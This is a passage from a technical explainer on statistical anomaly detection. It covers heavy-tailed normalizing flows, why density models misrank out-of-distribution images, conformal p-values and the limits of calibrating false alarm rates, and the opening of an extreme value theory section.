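where s is the sign of z, μ and σ set location and scale, and λ > 0 sets the weight of the tail, with separate values for the upper and lower sides.

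If erfc is the complementary error function, then u = erfc(|z|/√2) is the probability that a standard Gaussian draw falls farther from zero than z. If z is itself a standard Gaussian draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. With μ = 0 and σ = 1, the output exceeds x in size when u^(−λ) > 1 + λx, or equivalently when u < (1 + λx)^(−1/λ). Since u is uniform, this happens with probability (1 + λx)^(−1/λ). That is a power law with shape parameter ξ = λ, known in extreme value theory as a generalized Pareto distribution.

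Hickling and Prangle compared the layer with heavier-tailed bases on synthetic data, using flows that otherwise had the same architecture. All but one of the d variables were independent draws from a Student's t distribution, and the last equalled one of the others plus Gaussian noise. Each of ten repeats used 5,000 observations, 2,000 for training. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood per dimension on test data for d = 50; lower is better.

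| Model | ν = 0.5 | ν = 1 | ν = 2 | ν = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian base | failed | failed | 2.02 | 1.47 |
| Student's t base, tail weights learned | 7.49 | 2.65 | 1.99 | 1.47 |
| Student's t base, true tail weights given | 5.22 | 2.62 | 1.98 | 1.47 |
| Final tail layer, tail weights learned | 3.68 | 2.54 | 1.98 | 1.47 |

"Failed" means that at least one repeat did not converge. Giving the final layer the true tail weights did not change its scores here.

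The layer wins clearly when tails are extremely heavy, as at ν = 0.5 and ν = 1, where the data have no finite mean. At ν = 2, a Gaussian base loses only 0.04 nats per dimension, even though it has the wrong kind of tail. The choice of tail can still matter at ν = 30, despite the tie there, because a Student's t variable with 30 degrees of freedom falls outside ±6 with probability 1.4 in a million, about 200 times the probability for a Gaussian of the same variance.

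The layer changes the bulk of the distribution as well as the tails, so the earlier layers have to compensate. It also can't leave a Gaussian tail unchanged, because (1 + λx)^(−1/λ) approaches exp(−x) as λ approaches zero, and exp(−x) is still much heavier than a Gaussian tail. For a light-tailed variable, a detector built this way could overstate the false alarm rate and miss real anomalies. Hickling and Prangle set λ to 0.001 for such variables and saw no harm in their experiments, but they judged density estimates by likelihood.

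### Taking logarithms first

Pachebat (2026), in *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching*, changes the data instead of the model. Flow matching is a way of training a generative model in which a data point X₀ moves gradually towards Gaussian noise X₁ along the line

X_t = (1 − t)X₀ + tX₁, with t running from 0 to 1.

A network learns to predict the velocity X₁ − X₀ from X_t and t. To generate new data, the developer starts from fresh noise and follows the learned velocity backwards in small steps.

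Before training, Pachebat replaces each heavy-tailed coordinate x with sign(x) × log(1 + |x|), then applies the inverse to the generated samples. If P(X > x) = x^−α, then P(log X > y) = exp(−αy), so the logarithm turns a power-law tail into an exponential one, which is light. In the original units, a large value follows roughly X₀^(1−t) × exp(tX₁). As t increases, the power 1−t shrinks and the tail of X₀^(1−t) gradually becomes lighter, which is why the method is called "tail annealing".

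The benchmark had 144 configurations, with 10 to 100 dimensions, tail exponents from 1.5 to 2.5 and several kinds of dependence between variables. In each, 70 per cent of the coordinates had power-law tails and the rest were Gaussian. Pachebat trained every method 20 times per configuration on 10,000 samples and measured the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance probability has to move to turn the generated distribution into the true one. In 100 dimensions, the median distance over the heavy-tailed coordinates was 0.23 for tail annealing, 0.35 for Hickling and Prangle's layer with learned weights and 0.70 for a Student's t base. The relative error in the average of the largest 1 per cent of values was 0.27 for tail annealing, 0.68 for Hickling and Prangle's layer and 0.71 for the Student's t base.

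The advantage doesn't hold everywhere. On the Gaussian coordinates in 100 dimensions, tail annealing had a distance of 0.080, against 0.047 for the learned tail layer. Pachebat reports no severe divergences in 2,880 runs, but with an exponent of 1.5 in ten dimensions, 14 per cent of the runs ended with a distance above 1, compared with 8 per cent for the Student's t base. The comparison went no further than the 99.9th percentile, far short of the quantile needed for one false alarm in a million.

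Farther out, the Lipschitz argument applies again, because the velocity network is a Lipschitz function and so is any finite chain of steps that uses it. In log space, the generated values therefore have at most a Gaussian tail, whereas the transformed data have an exponential one. Undoing the logarithm gives a tail like a log-normal distribution's, which is heavy but eventually drops below every power law. Tail annealing may therefore follow a power law closely over the range of the data but fall below it outside that range.

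COMET flows, an earlier method in Hickling and Prangle's comparison, have the same limitation. They use a kernel estimate for the body of each variable's distribution and fit power-law tails separately, but the input to this construction is a Gaussian variable z passed through a logistic function. For large z, the logistic function gives an upper tail probability of about exp(−z), whereas the Gaussian's is nearer exp(−z²/2). Hickling and Prangle proved that the output never has a true power-law tail. Even so, COMET's likelihoods were close to those of Hickling and Prangle's layer in 5 and 10 dimensions.

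Pachebat's rerun of the same benchmark shows that models with the same likelihood can differ greatly in Wasserstein distance. With d = 50 and ν = 2, the final tail layer had a likelihood score of 2.01 whether it learned its tail weights or received the true ones. But the average Wasserstein distance was 0.74 with the true weights and 70 with learned ones. The standard error for the learned weights was 65, so a few very bad runs probably account for most of that average.

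### Getting the height of the tail right

A model with the right exponent can still have the wrong false alarm rate. With a Student's t base with ν = 3, changing the map's slope in the tail from 1 to 10 makes the tail probability 10³ = 1,000 times higher but leaves the exponent at 3. Only readings near the tail can determine that slope. The effect of an error in scale grows with distance under a Gaussian, but not under a power law. If the model's width is too small by a factor of 1.1, the actual false alarm rate is 1.1³, or 1.33, times the stated rate at every threshold far enough out.

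Errors in the exponent compound further into the tail, and the exponent has to be estimated from the largest readings. The usual method is the Hill estimator, which divides each of the k largest values by the next largest value and averages the logarithms of these ratios. The result estimates ξ, the reciprocal of the exponent, and for an exact power law its relative standard error is about 1/√k. If the operator uses the top 5 per cent of 2,000 readings, k is 100 and the standard error is 10 per cent. For a value that one normal reading in a million exceeds, the estimated rate is then 2.7 in a million if ξ is one standard error too high, and 0.3 in a million if it is one too low. Real tails follow a power law only approximately, which adds more error.

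Estimates of tail weight were inaccurate in experiments. Jaini and colleagues estimated ξ at 0.81 for the target and 0.15 for the Gaussian, when the true values were 0.5 and 0. In Pachebat's benchmark, the estimated exponents for the Gaussian coordinates were about 6, although a Gaussian decays faster than any power. Pachebat calls such estimates notoriously unstable and uses them only to decide whether to transform a coordinate, with a cut-off at 4. Learning the tail weights together with the rest of the model is not a reliable alternative. On daily returns of 100 to 300 stocks, Hickling and Prangle got better results by estimating the weights first and then holding them fixed.

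These repairs do little for images. A pixel's brightness lies between fixed limits, so its distribution has no heavy tail for a model to fit badly. An image is unusual because of how its pixels combine, and flows can assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar kinds of images than to the kind they were trained on.

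## Would a perfect density make a perfect detector?

Experiments on images cast doubt on whether fixing the estimation errors described so far would be enough to make a good detector. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained a Glow flow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then scored photographs of house numbers from SVHN. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the density divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher density. Held-out CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits, and a typical house number had roughly 10^994 times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 image. A detector that flags low density would flag the animals and vehicles before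 the house numbers.

The same thing happened when they trained on clothing and tested on handwritten digits, and with two other kinds of density model. It did not happen in reverse. A flow trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 images lower likelihoods. Averaging five separately trained flows made almost no difference. Images of a single flat colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

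Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean pixel values but less variance. Lower variance can raise likelihood, as a one-dimensional example shows. Under a standard Gaussian model, data with mean 0 and standard deviation τ have an average log density of −½ log 2π − τ²/2, which rises as τ shrinks. For flows that change volume by the same factor at every image, a rough approximation gave SVHN a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 whatever the flow's parameters. Fading images towards grey, which reduces their variance, also raised their likelihood.

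In the Gaussian version, narrower data will have a higher average likelihood than the normal data even if the model's density is exactly right for the normal data.

### Typical points and probable points

High dimensions make this much worse. A standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions has its highest density at the origin, about 10^217 times the density at a typical sample. But its samples lie about √1000 = 31.6 from the origin, give or take 0.7, and fewer than one in 10^20 comes within 25 of the origin. The density falls with distance r as exp(−r²/2), while the volume at that distance grows as r^999, and their product peaks near 31.6. If the anomaly score is −log p(x), a reading at the origin gets the lowest possible score and a p-value of 1, even though normal data practically never fall there.

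Information theorists use the name "typical set" for the points whose negative log density is close to its average. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggested flagging whatever falls outside it. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) also starts from the observation that the typical set and the high-density region may not coincide. The 2019 test works on a batch of observations:

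1. Average −log p(x) over the training data.
2. Average it over the new batch.
3. Flag the batch if the two averages differ by more than a threshold, in either direction. Batches resampled from held-out normal data set the threshold.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged every batch of ten house numbers and about 1 per cent of normal batches. But it flagged only 42 per cent of pairs of house numbers, and an operator often has to judge one observation at a time. Larger batches don't always help. When Glow was trained on celebrity faces, the average for CIFAR images was closer to the training average than the average for held-out faces was, so no threshold could reliably separate the two. With another model, PixelCNN, trained on clothing, the test flagged 3 to 5 per cent of normal batches instead of the intended 1 per cent.

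Being small and holding nearly all the probability is not a reason to prefer the typical set, because other sets share both properties. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, consider strings of independent bits, each equal to 1 with probability 0.75. In a typical string of 100 bits, about 75 are ones. The string of all ones is not typical, but it is 3^25, or about 850 billion, times as probable as any particular string with 75 ones. Replacing one of those strings in the typical set with the all-ones string gives a set that is the same size and slightly more probable.

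### A change of units changes what looks rare

Le Lan and Dinh argue that a detector with unlimited data should give the same answer after any continuous, invertible change of coordinates, because whether a pump is behaving oddly shouldn't depend on the units of the readings. The answers of density-based detectors can change under such a transformation, even in one dimension.

Suppose the vibration power X of a healthy pump has density exp(−x) for x > 0. Engineers often record power in decibels, a logarithmic scale. By the change-of-variables formula, the density per unit of log x is x·exp(−x). The table compares a high reading, perhaps from a worn bearing, with a very low one, perhaps from a loose sensor. Each p-value is the probability that a healthy pump gives a reading with a density at least as low.

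| Reading | Density in x | P-value | Density in log x | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 0.034 | 0.041 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.0011 |

If the operator sets each threshold for a 1% false alarm rate, the first detector flags the bearing and misses the sensor, while the second does the opposite. Both use the exact density and have exactly that false alarm rate.

A change of coordinates can remove all differences in density. Suppose we record U = F(X) instead of X, where F(x) = 1 − exp(−x) is the distribution function of X, the probability of a reading no higher than x. The density of X and the slope of F are both exp(−x) at x, so the density of U is exp(−x)/exp(−x) = 1 everywhere between 0 and 1. The readings 5 and 0.001 become 0.993 and 0.001, with equal densities. The typicality test can't separate them either, because every point now has the average log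 density. The same construction works for any continuous distribution with positive density. In several dimensions, it transforms one coordinate at a time, conditioning on the earlier ones.

The probability that X exceeds 5 is the same as the probability that U exceeds 0.993, so changing variables preserves tail probabilities. But someone has to choose "exceeds 5" as the event of interest, and the density no longer gives a reason to choose it.

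Le Lan and Dinh also prove that stretching a single coordinate can make the density equal any continuous score that stays above some positive number. Stretching by p(x)/s(x) at each point turns the density p(x) into the desired score s(x). Requiring the new coordinates to follow a standard distribution such as a Gaussian doesn't prevent this kind of manipulation. In two or more dimensions, a local rotation can swap an ordinary point with an outlier and leave the overall distribution unchanged. So training a flow to turn ordinary data into a Gaussian doesn't determine which points end up in the Gaussian's tail.

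These maps are contrived, but ordinary data formats can cause the same problem. In one of their examples, almost all the pixels in an image are shades of black, spread evenly over a cube of colour values 10 units on a side. About one in 1,000 is white, within a cube one unit on a side, and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey, also within a unit cube. The black cube has 1,000 times the volume of the white one, so black and white have the same density. A perfect density model flags the almost invisible dark grey pixels but never the white ones.

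One remedy is to score each point by the ratio p(x)/b(x), where b is a second density, called the background. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. If b is the true distribution of the anomalies, flagging low ratios gives the highest possible power for any given false alarm rate, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Plain density scoring is the special case of a uniform background. In the pump example, using the density in x amounts to assuming that faults are spread evenly over power, and using the density in log x amounts to assuming that they are spread evenly over decibels.

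### Exact false alarm rates without power

Zhang and colleagues proved that no score can do without such an assumption. For practically any score, even one calculated from the true density, there are anomalies that it flags exactly as often as normal data, whatever the threshold. The argument relies on the score being a single number that many different observations share. If we replace each normal observation with another that has the same score, always choosing from some small subset, the distribution of the observations changes but the distribution of their scores doesn't, so the detector flags the same share of them.

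Suppose a plant has 1,000 sensors whose normal values are independent standard Gaussians, and the operator knows this exactly. The density of a reading from all the sensors depends only on its distance from the origin, and falls as that distance grows. One detector looks for unusually large distances, another for unusually small ones, and a third for either. Each flags exactly 1 per cent of normal readings. The table gives their power against three faults. Every sensor's standard deviation shrinks by a tenth in the first fault and grows by a tenth in the second. In the third, all the sensors show the same value as each other, but the distance from the origin varies as it normally would.

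| Detector flags | Spread shrinks | Spread grows | Sensors all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large distances | below 1 in 10 trillion | 97 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Small distances | 99 per cent | below 1 in a billion | 1 per cent |
| Either | 98 per cent | 96 per cent | 1 per cent |

The first detector is the usual one, and it does far worse on the first fault than flagging readings at random. Flagging both extremes, as the typicality test does, has little downside here and detects both changes in spread. But no threshold on the density helps detect the third fault, although anyone looking at the sensors would spot it at once.

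Calibration and power are therefore separate requirements. The false alarm rate depends only on the scores of normal data, so an operator can in principle calibrate any score, even a random number, by counting how often normal data triggers an alarm. Power depends on whether anomalies score differently from normal data, which normal data alone cannot show.

### Were the image models wrong?

The theorem doesn't determine which explanation is right for the house numbers. Zhang and colleagues blame estimation error. They argue that nobody would expect to draw a house number from the distribution behind CIFAR-10, even with infinitely many samples. If so, the true density at every house number is zero, and a perfect model would rank every house number below every CIFAR-10 image. Changing coordinates wouldn't alter that, because a density of zero stays zero.

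As with the earlier Cauchy contamination, such an error would reduce the likelihood very little. Zhang and colleagues imagine a million equally probable normal images and 10,000 possible anomalous ones. If a model moves 1 per cent of the probability to the anomalies, each anomaly has a probability of 1 in a million, slightly more than the 0.99 in a million for each normal image. The average log-likelihood drops by only 0.01 nats, and 99 per cent of the model's samples are still normal. With 100 possible anomalies, the model needs to move only 0.01 per cent of the probability, and the drop is 0.0001 nats. Smooth images such as house numbers may well occupy a much smaller volume than textured ones, though this is hard to verify.

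Le Lan and Dinh doubt that the two kinds of image are so cleanly separated, since adding any Gaussian noise to either makes its density positive everywhere. Zhang and colleagues concede that their assumption is untestable, but they found that a PixelCNN++ model could be trained to lower its density on unfamiliar images while keeping a high likelihood on normal ones. This shows that the architecture allows a better detector, but it doesn't establish the true density of unfamiliar images.

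For many practical problems, the assumption that normal and anomalous data don't overlap is clearly false. A healthy pump sometimes gives a reading of 5, and so does a worn one. When the data overlap, every detector will make errors, and a better density model can even be a worse detector. Zhang and colleagues showed this by treating a trained Glow flow as the true distribution and fitting a second flow to 40,000 of its samples. The second flow was a poor copy, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45 for the original, yet it separated celebrity faces from the normal samples slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96. If there were no overlap, a perfect density would catch every anomaly with no false alarms, and nobody would need to choose a threshold in the tail.

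### Supplying examples of anomalies

If a detector has to assume something about anomalies, the developer can supply the assumption as data. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained detectors on normal data and a large set of outliers. For density models, they added a penalty whenever an outlier's negative log-likelihood did not exceed a normal image's by a set margin. They applied this to a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, using varied photographs from the web as outliers. The model's AUROC for detecting images of house numbers rose from 0.158 to 0.758. Even so, a threshold that caught 95 per cent of the house numbers also flagged 86.9 per cent of normal images, down from 98.8 per cent.

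The method assumes that what a model learns from the auxiliary outliers carries over to anomalies it has never seen. The two don't have to be closely alike, since exposure to natural photographs improved a house-number classifier's AUROC on icons from 0.964 to 0.998. But the outliers had to be varied and realistic, and in the text experiments, making them more like the normal data helped. When Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to normal images, the network learned to recognise the noise and got no better at detecting anything else. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, likewise found that training on perturbed inputs fails for certain kinds of unfamiliar data.

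More recent work suggests that even whether a score ranks anomalies as more or less unusual than normal data can depend on the anomaly. In *Testing the Test*, Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) examined a common benchmark design that treats one class of a labelled dataset as anomalous and the rest as normal. They held out each class in turn and applied three standard scores, based on distances, local density or how easily random splits isolate a point. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC fell below 0.5 in 43 per cent of cases with raw pixels and in 50 per cent with neural network features. Only 3 per cent of the AUROCs with network features were within 0.05 of chance, so most of those reversals were more than noise. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, 43 per cent of the pixel results were that close to chance, so the reversals there are less convincing.

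Ascárate and colleagues attribute the reversals to overlap between the classes, which they measure by the share of an image's nearest neighbours that belong to a different class. This share was about 0.24 for clothing images, where reversals were rarest, and between 0.76 and 0.84 for the other two datasets. Overlap doesn't explain everything, because switching from pixels to network features for the clothing images left the overlap almost the same but raised the reversal rate from 3 to 23 per cent.

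Flipping the score improves detection for the classes whose scores were reversed but worsens it for the others. Held-out normal images could calibrate the score in either direction, but choosing the direction requires some knowledge of the anomalies.

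## How far can held-out normal data calibrate a threshold?

An operator who distrusts the probabilities from a learned density can still use the density to rank readings. The operator keeps some normal readings out of training, scores them with the trained detector, and compares each new score with theirs. If only 3 of 9,999 held-out readings scored as high as the new one, such scores are rare for a healthy pump, no matter how inaccurate the model's tail probabilities are.

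This is a form of conformal prediction, a family of methods that rely on ranks instead of assumptions about the shape of a distribution. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, took a p-value from earlier work in that field and studied what it guarantees when a detector tests many new observations. The operator splits the normal readings in two, trains the detector on one part, and scores the other part, the calibration set. If the calibration set has n readings, a new reading with score s has the conformal p-value

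p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as s)/(n + 1).

In the example above, p is 4/10,000. To keep the false alarm rate at or below α, the detector flags a reading when p ≤ α.

### Why the p-value is valid

The proof needs only exchangeability, the assumption that shuffling the calibration readings and a new normal reading together does not change their joint distribution. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (Araz and Spannowsky, 2026) gives the full proof. Without ties, it goes as follows.

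1. Add the new score to the n calibration scores, and let R be its rank from the top among all n + 1. Then R − 1 calibration scores are larger, so p = R/(n + 1).
2. If the new reading is normal, exchangeability makes it equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n + 1.
3. The detector flags the reading when R ≤ α(n + 1). The number of ranks that satisfy this is α(n + 1) rounded down, so the probability of a false alarm is that number divided by n + 1, which is at most α.

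The guarantee still holds when scores tie, because the formula counts every tied calibration score as at least as large as the new one, which can only raise p. The guarantee does depend on the added 1s. Without them, a reading that outscored the whole calibration set would get a p-value of zero, although a normal reading does this with probability 1/(n + 1).

The proof does not depend on the quality of the model. In the earlier pump example, the true standard deviation was 1.1 and the model's was 1. For a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the model puts the threshold at 3.29, where the actual rate is 1 in 360. With 9,999 calibration readings, the conformal threshold is the tenth-highest calibration score, which typically comes from a reading about 3.6 from zero. The false alarm rate then averages exactly 1 in 1,000.

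Exchangeability can fail, for example if the pump wears out after the operator collects the calibration set. Weighted conformal p-values can correct for some changes of this kind. The detector also has to score calibration and new readings with the same fixed function. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) warns that several popular detectors, including ECOD and COPOD, don't do this, so their conformal p-values are not valid.

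### The smallest possible p-value

The new reading's rank can't be lower than 1, so its p-value can't be lower than 1/(n + 1). With 50,000 calibration readings, the lowest possible p-value is 1 in 50,001. If the operator allows at most one false alarm per million normal readings, no reading can trigger an alarm. The guarantee still holds, because the false alarm rate is zero, but the detector also detects no faults. A pump vibrating hard enough to break apart gets the same p-value as a healthy one whose reading just exceeds the calibration maximum.

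A five-sigma p-value is about 1 in 3.5 million, so a single reading can reach it only with about 3.5 million calibration readings. Araz and Spannowsky, writing about searches for new particles, likewise say a single collision event would need over 3 million. The largest calibration set in their worked example had 380,000 events. They avoid the limit by counting the events with p-values below 0.05, since an excess of moderately unusual events can be significant even if no single event is.

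A normal reading outscores all n calibration readings with probability 1/(n + 1), whatever the distribution of scores, as long as there are no ties. Any detector that flags every such reading therefore has a false alarm rate of at least 1/(n + 1), whether or not it uses the formula. To get below this floor, it would have to flag only readings that exceed the calibration maximum by some margin, and choosing that margin takes an assumption about how far normal scores extend. *Inductive randomness predictors* (2025) reports that other valid methods dominate conformal predictors of this type, but leaves open whether any of those methods is clearly more useful.

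### What a run without alarms shows

Held-out data can also check a threshold that the operator chose in some other way, such as from the model's own probabilities. Suppose the detector processes n independent normal readings without an alarm. If its false alarm rate is q, the chance of this is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because −log 0.05 is very nearly 3. The operator can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 3/n, a result that statisticians call the rule of three.

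For 50,000 readings, this gives the limit of 1 in 17,000 mentioned earlier. The table shows how many readings other rates require and how long they take to collect at one a minute.

| Target false alarm rate | Calibration readings for a p-value this small | Alarm-free readings for a 95 per cent bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 (17 hours) | 3,000 (2 days) |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 million (1.9 years) | 3 million (5.7 years) |
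| 1 in 3.5 million (five sigma) | 3.5 million (6.6 years) | 10.4 million (20 years) |

These figures are optimistic for a real pump, because consecutive readings tend to resemble each other. A million readings taken a minute apart may carry much less information about the tail than a million independent ones.

### One calibration set may be unlucky

The two data columns differ because they concern different guarantees. A conformal p-value is valid on average over all the calibration sets the operator might have collected, but the operator collects one set and may use it for years. Bates and colleagues point out that validity on average gives a company with one expensive dataset little information about how its detector will perform.

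Each calibration score has a true tail probability, the share of normal readings that score at least as high. If scores are continuous, the tail probabilities of the n calibration scores are independent draws from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and the highest score has the lowest probability. A detector that flags every reading above the kth-highest calibration score therefore has an actual false alarm rate equal to the kth-smallest of the n draws. Across calibration sets, this rate follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, with a mean of k/(n + 1) and a standard deviation of roughly 1/√k of the mean when k is much smaller than n.

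Bates and colleagues take this result from earlier research. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) examined which guarantees still hold when the data used to build a predictor are fixed. The table gives the middle 95 per cent of the distribution for 1,000 calibration readings.

| Threshold | Average false alarm rate | Range across calibration sets |
|---|---|---|
| 100th-highest score | 10 per cent | 8.2 to 11.9 per cent |
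| 10th-highest score | 1 per cent | 0.5 to 1.7 per cent |
| Highest score | 0.1 per cent | 0.003 to 0.37 per cent |

With the threshold at the highest score, the top of the range is nearly 150 times the bottom. About 37 per cent of calibration sets give a rate above the average, and 5 per cent give one above 3 in 1,000. The rule of three applies again because the chance that the actual rate exceeds q is (1 − q)ⁿ.

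A larger calibration set doesn't narrow the relative range if the operator uses it only to set a stricter threshold. With a million readings and the threshold at the highest score, the rate is uncertain by a factor of nearly 150, from about 1 in 40 million to 1 in 270,000. Getting within about 10 per cent of a rate of one in a million requires a k of about 100. That takes 100 million readings, as many as measuring the rate by counting.

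### Errors that every later reading shares

An unlucky calibration set raises or lowers the chance of a false alarm on every later reading. Suppose the operator sets the threshold at the tenth-highest of 1,000 scores and monitors the pump for a year, or 525,600 readings. The expected number of false alarms is about 5,250. If each reading had an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the standard deviation would be about 72. But the threshold varies with the calibration set, and the middle 95 per cent of calibration sets give expected totals from about 2,500 to 8,900.

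Araz and Spannowsky measured this extra variation in simulations. With m test readings and n calibration readings, the variance of the number of alarms was about (1 + m/n) times the value for independent readings. For the pump, that multiplies the standard deviation by about 23, to roughly 1,650.

Bates and colleagues prove that any two p-values computed from the same calibration set of n readings have a correlation of only 1/(n + 2), but these small correlations add up when a test combines many p-values. Fisher's combination test adds the logarithms of the p-values to judge whether a whole batch is normal, and its usual cut-off assumes the p-values are independent. For large batches with three times as many readings as the calibration set, the test's false alarm rate averages 20.5 per cent when its stated rate is 5 per cent. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the rate is above 71 per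 cent.

### Paying for a stronger guarantee

Bates and colleagues correct conformal p-values to protect an operator who has one particular calibration set. They choose numbers b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the i-th smallest of n uniform draws is at most bᵢ for every i at once. They then replace a conformal p-value of i/(n + 1) with bᵢ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the actual false alarm rate is no higher than the stated one at any threshold, so the operator can choose the threshold after seeing the calibration scores.

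The choice of sequence matters most in the tail. A standard bound adds the same margin to every p-value, which for n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1 would raise the smallest one from 0.001 to about 0.04. Bates and colleagues prefer a sequence that stays tight for small p-values, with

b₁ = 1 − δ^(2/n) ≈ 2 log(1/δ)/n.

This raises the smallest p-value only to 0.0046, and a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. But because the smallest p-value is higher, about 16 million calibration readings are now needed for a single reading to reach five sigma with δ = 0.1.

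The experiments compared ordinary conformal p-values with a corrected version, aiming to keep false alarms to at most a fifth of all flags on average. The loss of power from the correction varied widely. Average power barely changed on the Shuttle benchmark, from 98.1 to 98.0 per cent, but fell from 41.7 to 9.6 per cent on a set of handwritten digits. The stronger guarantee may reduce power only slightly when faults are easy to recognise, but remove most of it when they are subtle.

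### Anomalies hidden in the calibration set

Calibration data may include anomalies that nobody noticed, such as fraudulent payments recorded as legitimate. If these anomalies score high, as they should with a good detector, they push the threshold up. The detector then raises fewer false alarms than intended and misses more real anomalies.

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, put a bound on the effect. Let the calibration set contain n₀ normal readings and n₁ hidden anomalies, and let F be the expected share of those anomalies that score no higher than the threshold. The false alarm rate is then at most

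α − [n₁/(n₀ + 1)] × (1 − α − F).

The bound is below α if, on average, more than a share α of the hidden anomalies score above the threshold. The false alarm rate can exceed α when hidden anomalies tend to score lower than normal data, as house numbers did under the flow trained on CIFAR-10. Even then, F is at most 1, so the bound is at most roughly α(1 + n₁/n₀). If 5 per cent of the calibration set is anomalous, a stated rate of 1 per cent becomes at most about 1.05 per cent.

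Araz and Spannowsky note that the usual protection can also fail when anomalies contaminate the detector's training data. This is plausible, because the detector may then learn to score anomalies as normal.

The loss of power is usually the bigger problem. Bashari and colleagues tested it on six image collections, with CIFAR-10 photographs as normal data, other images as anomalies, and a target false alarm rate of 1 per cent.

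| Share of anomalies in the calibration set | Actual false alarm rate | Power lost compared with clean calibration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 0.8 per cent | 14 per cent |
| 3 per cent | 0.5 per cent | 35 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 0.4 per cent | 49 per cent |

Much less contamination can do the same harm farther into the tail. Suppose a calibration set of 99,999 readings includes ten anomalies that outscore every normal reading. With a target of one false alarm in 100, the threshold is the 1,000th-highest score, and the ten anomalies barely change it. With a target of one in 10,000, the threshold is the tenth-highest score, which is the lowest of the anomalies' scores, so the detector will miss any new fault that scores below all ten.

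Deleting the highest calibration scores to remove anomalies also removes normal readings from the tail. If an operator deletes the top 5 per cent of a set that contains no anomalies, then sets the threshold at the top 1 per cent of what remains, the false alarm rate is about 6 per cent. When Bashari and colleagues deleted as many top scores as there were anomalies, the false alarm rate rose to 1.7, 2.7 and 3.6 per cent at the three levels of contamination.

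They did better by having a person inspect the 50 highest-scoring calibration images and remove only the confirmed anomalies. This kept the false alarm rate at or below about 1 per cent and recovered all of the lost power at 1 per cent contamination and most of it at 3 and 5 per cent. Inspecting 50 randomly chosen images instead, and calibrating only on the normal ones, gave no power, because with at most 50 calibration images no p-value can be lower than 1/51, or about 2 per cent.

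### Trying to get below the floor

Splitting the data raises the lowest possible p-value. If an operator has 1,000 normal readings and uses half for training, that minimum is 1 in 501. Cross-conformal methods use every reading for both training and calibration. The operator divides the data into, say, ten parts, trains a model on nine, scores the tenth, and repeats this until every part has been scored. The leave-one-out version holds back a single reading each time. Bootstrap versions train models on random resamples of the data and score each reading with the models whose resamples left it out.

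These methods lower the floor to about 1 in 1,001, but they weaken the guarantee. The calibration scores come from different models, and a new reading's score may combine several models' scores, so the simple argument about ranks no longer applies. Hennhöfer and colleagues, whose software package nonconform includes these methods, say that the guarantees vary by method and do not match the exact guarantee of a single split. Versions that keep only one final model also depend on that model staying nearly the same when its training data change slightly. Resampling also can't add information about rarer events, since no resample contains a reading more extreme than those in the original data.

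The package can also replace the count of calibration scores with a kernel density estimate. The resulting p-values vary smoothly and can be arbitrarily small. Hennhöfer and colleagues call this option "strictly not conformal" because it has no finite-sample guarantee, and any guarantee for very large samples needs further assumptions about the distribution.

Beyond the highest calibration score, the kernel determines the p-value, just as it determined the tail when the operator applied it to the readings. Suppose normal readings follow a standard Gaussian, the score is x²/2, and the highest of 1,000 calibration scores is 5.4. A normal reading falls at least 4 from zero with probability 1 in 15,800, or about once every 11 days at one reading a minute. A reading of 4 scores 8, and a Gaussian kernel of width 0.2 gives that score a p-value of about 10^−41, which makes the reading seem practically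 impossible. The conformal p-value is 1 in 1,001, which is about 16 times too high but much closer to the true probability.

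## Can extreme value theory supply the missing tail?

A kernel continues the tail past the highest calibration score, but its shape doesn't depend on how the scores behave. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes, gives a reason to prefer one family of curves. *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory* (Siffer, Fouque and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the theory's purpose with the North Sea flood of 1953, which killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands. Scientists then had to work out how high to build dikes so that waves would almost never exceed them, although such waves are too rare to count. An operator who has 10,000 calibration scores and wants one false alarm in a million faces the same problem, because a conformal p-value can't fall below 1 in 10,001.

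### Excesses over a high threshold

Pick a high threshold u and keep only the scores S above it. The amount by which a score exceeds u is its excess, y. For a broad class of distributions, the distribution of the excesses approaches a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) as u rises:

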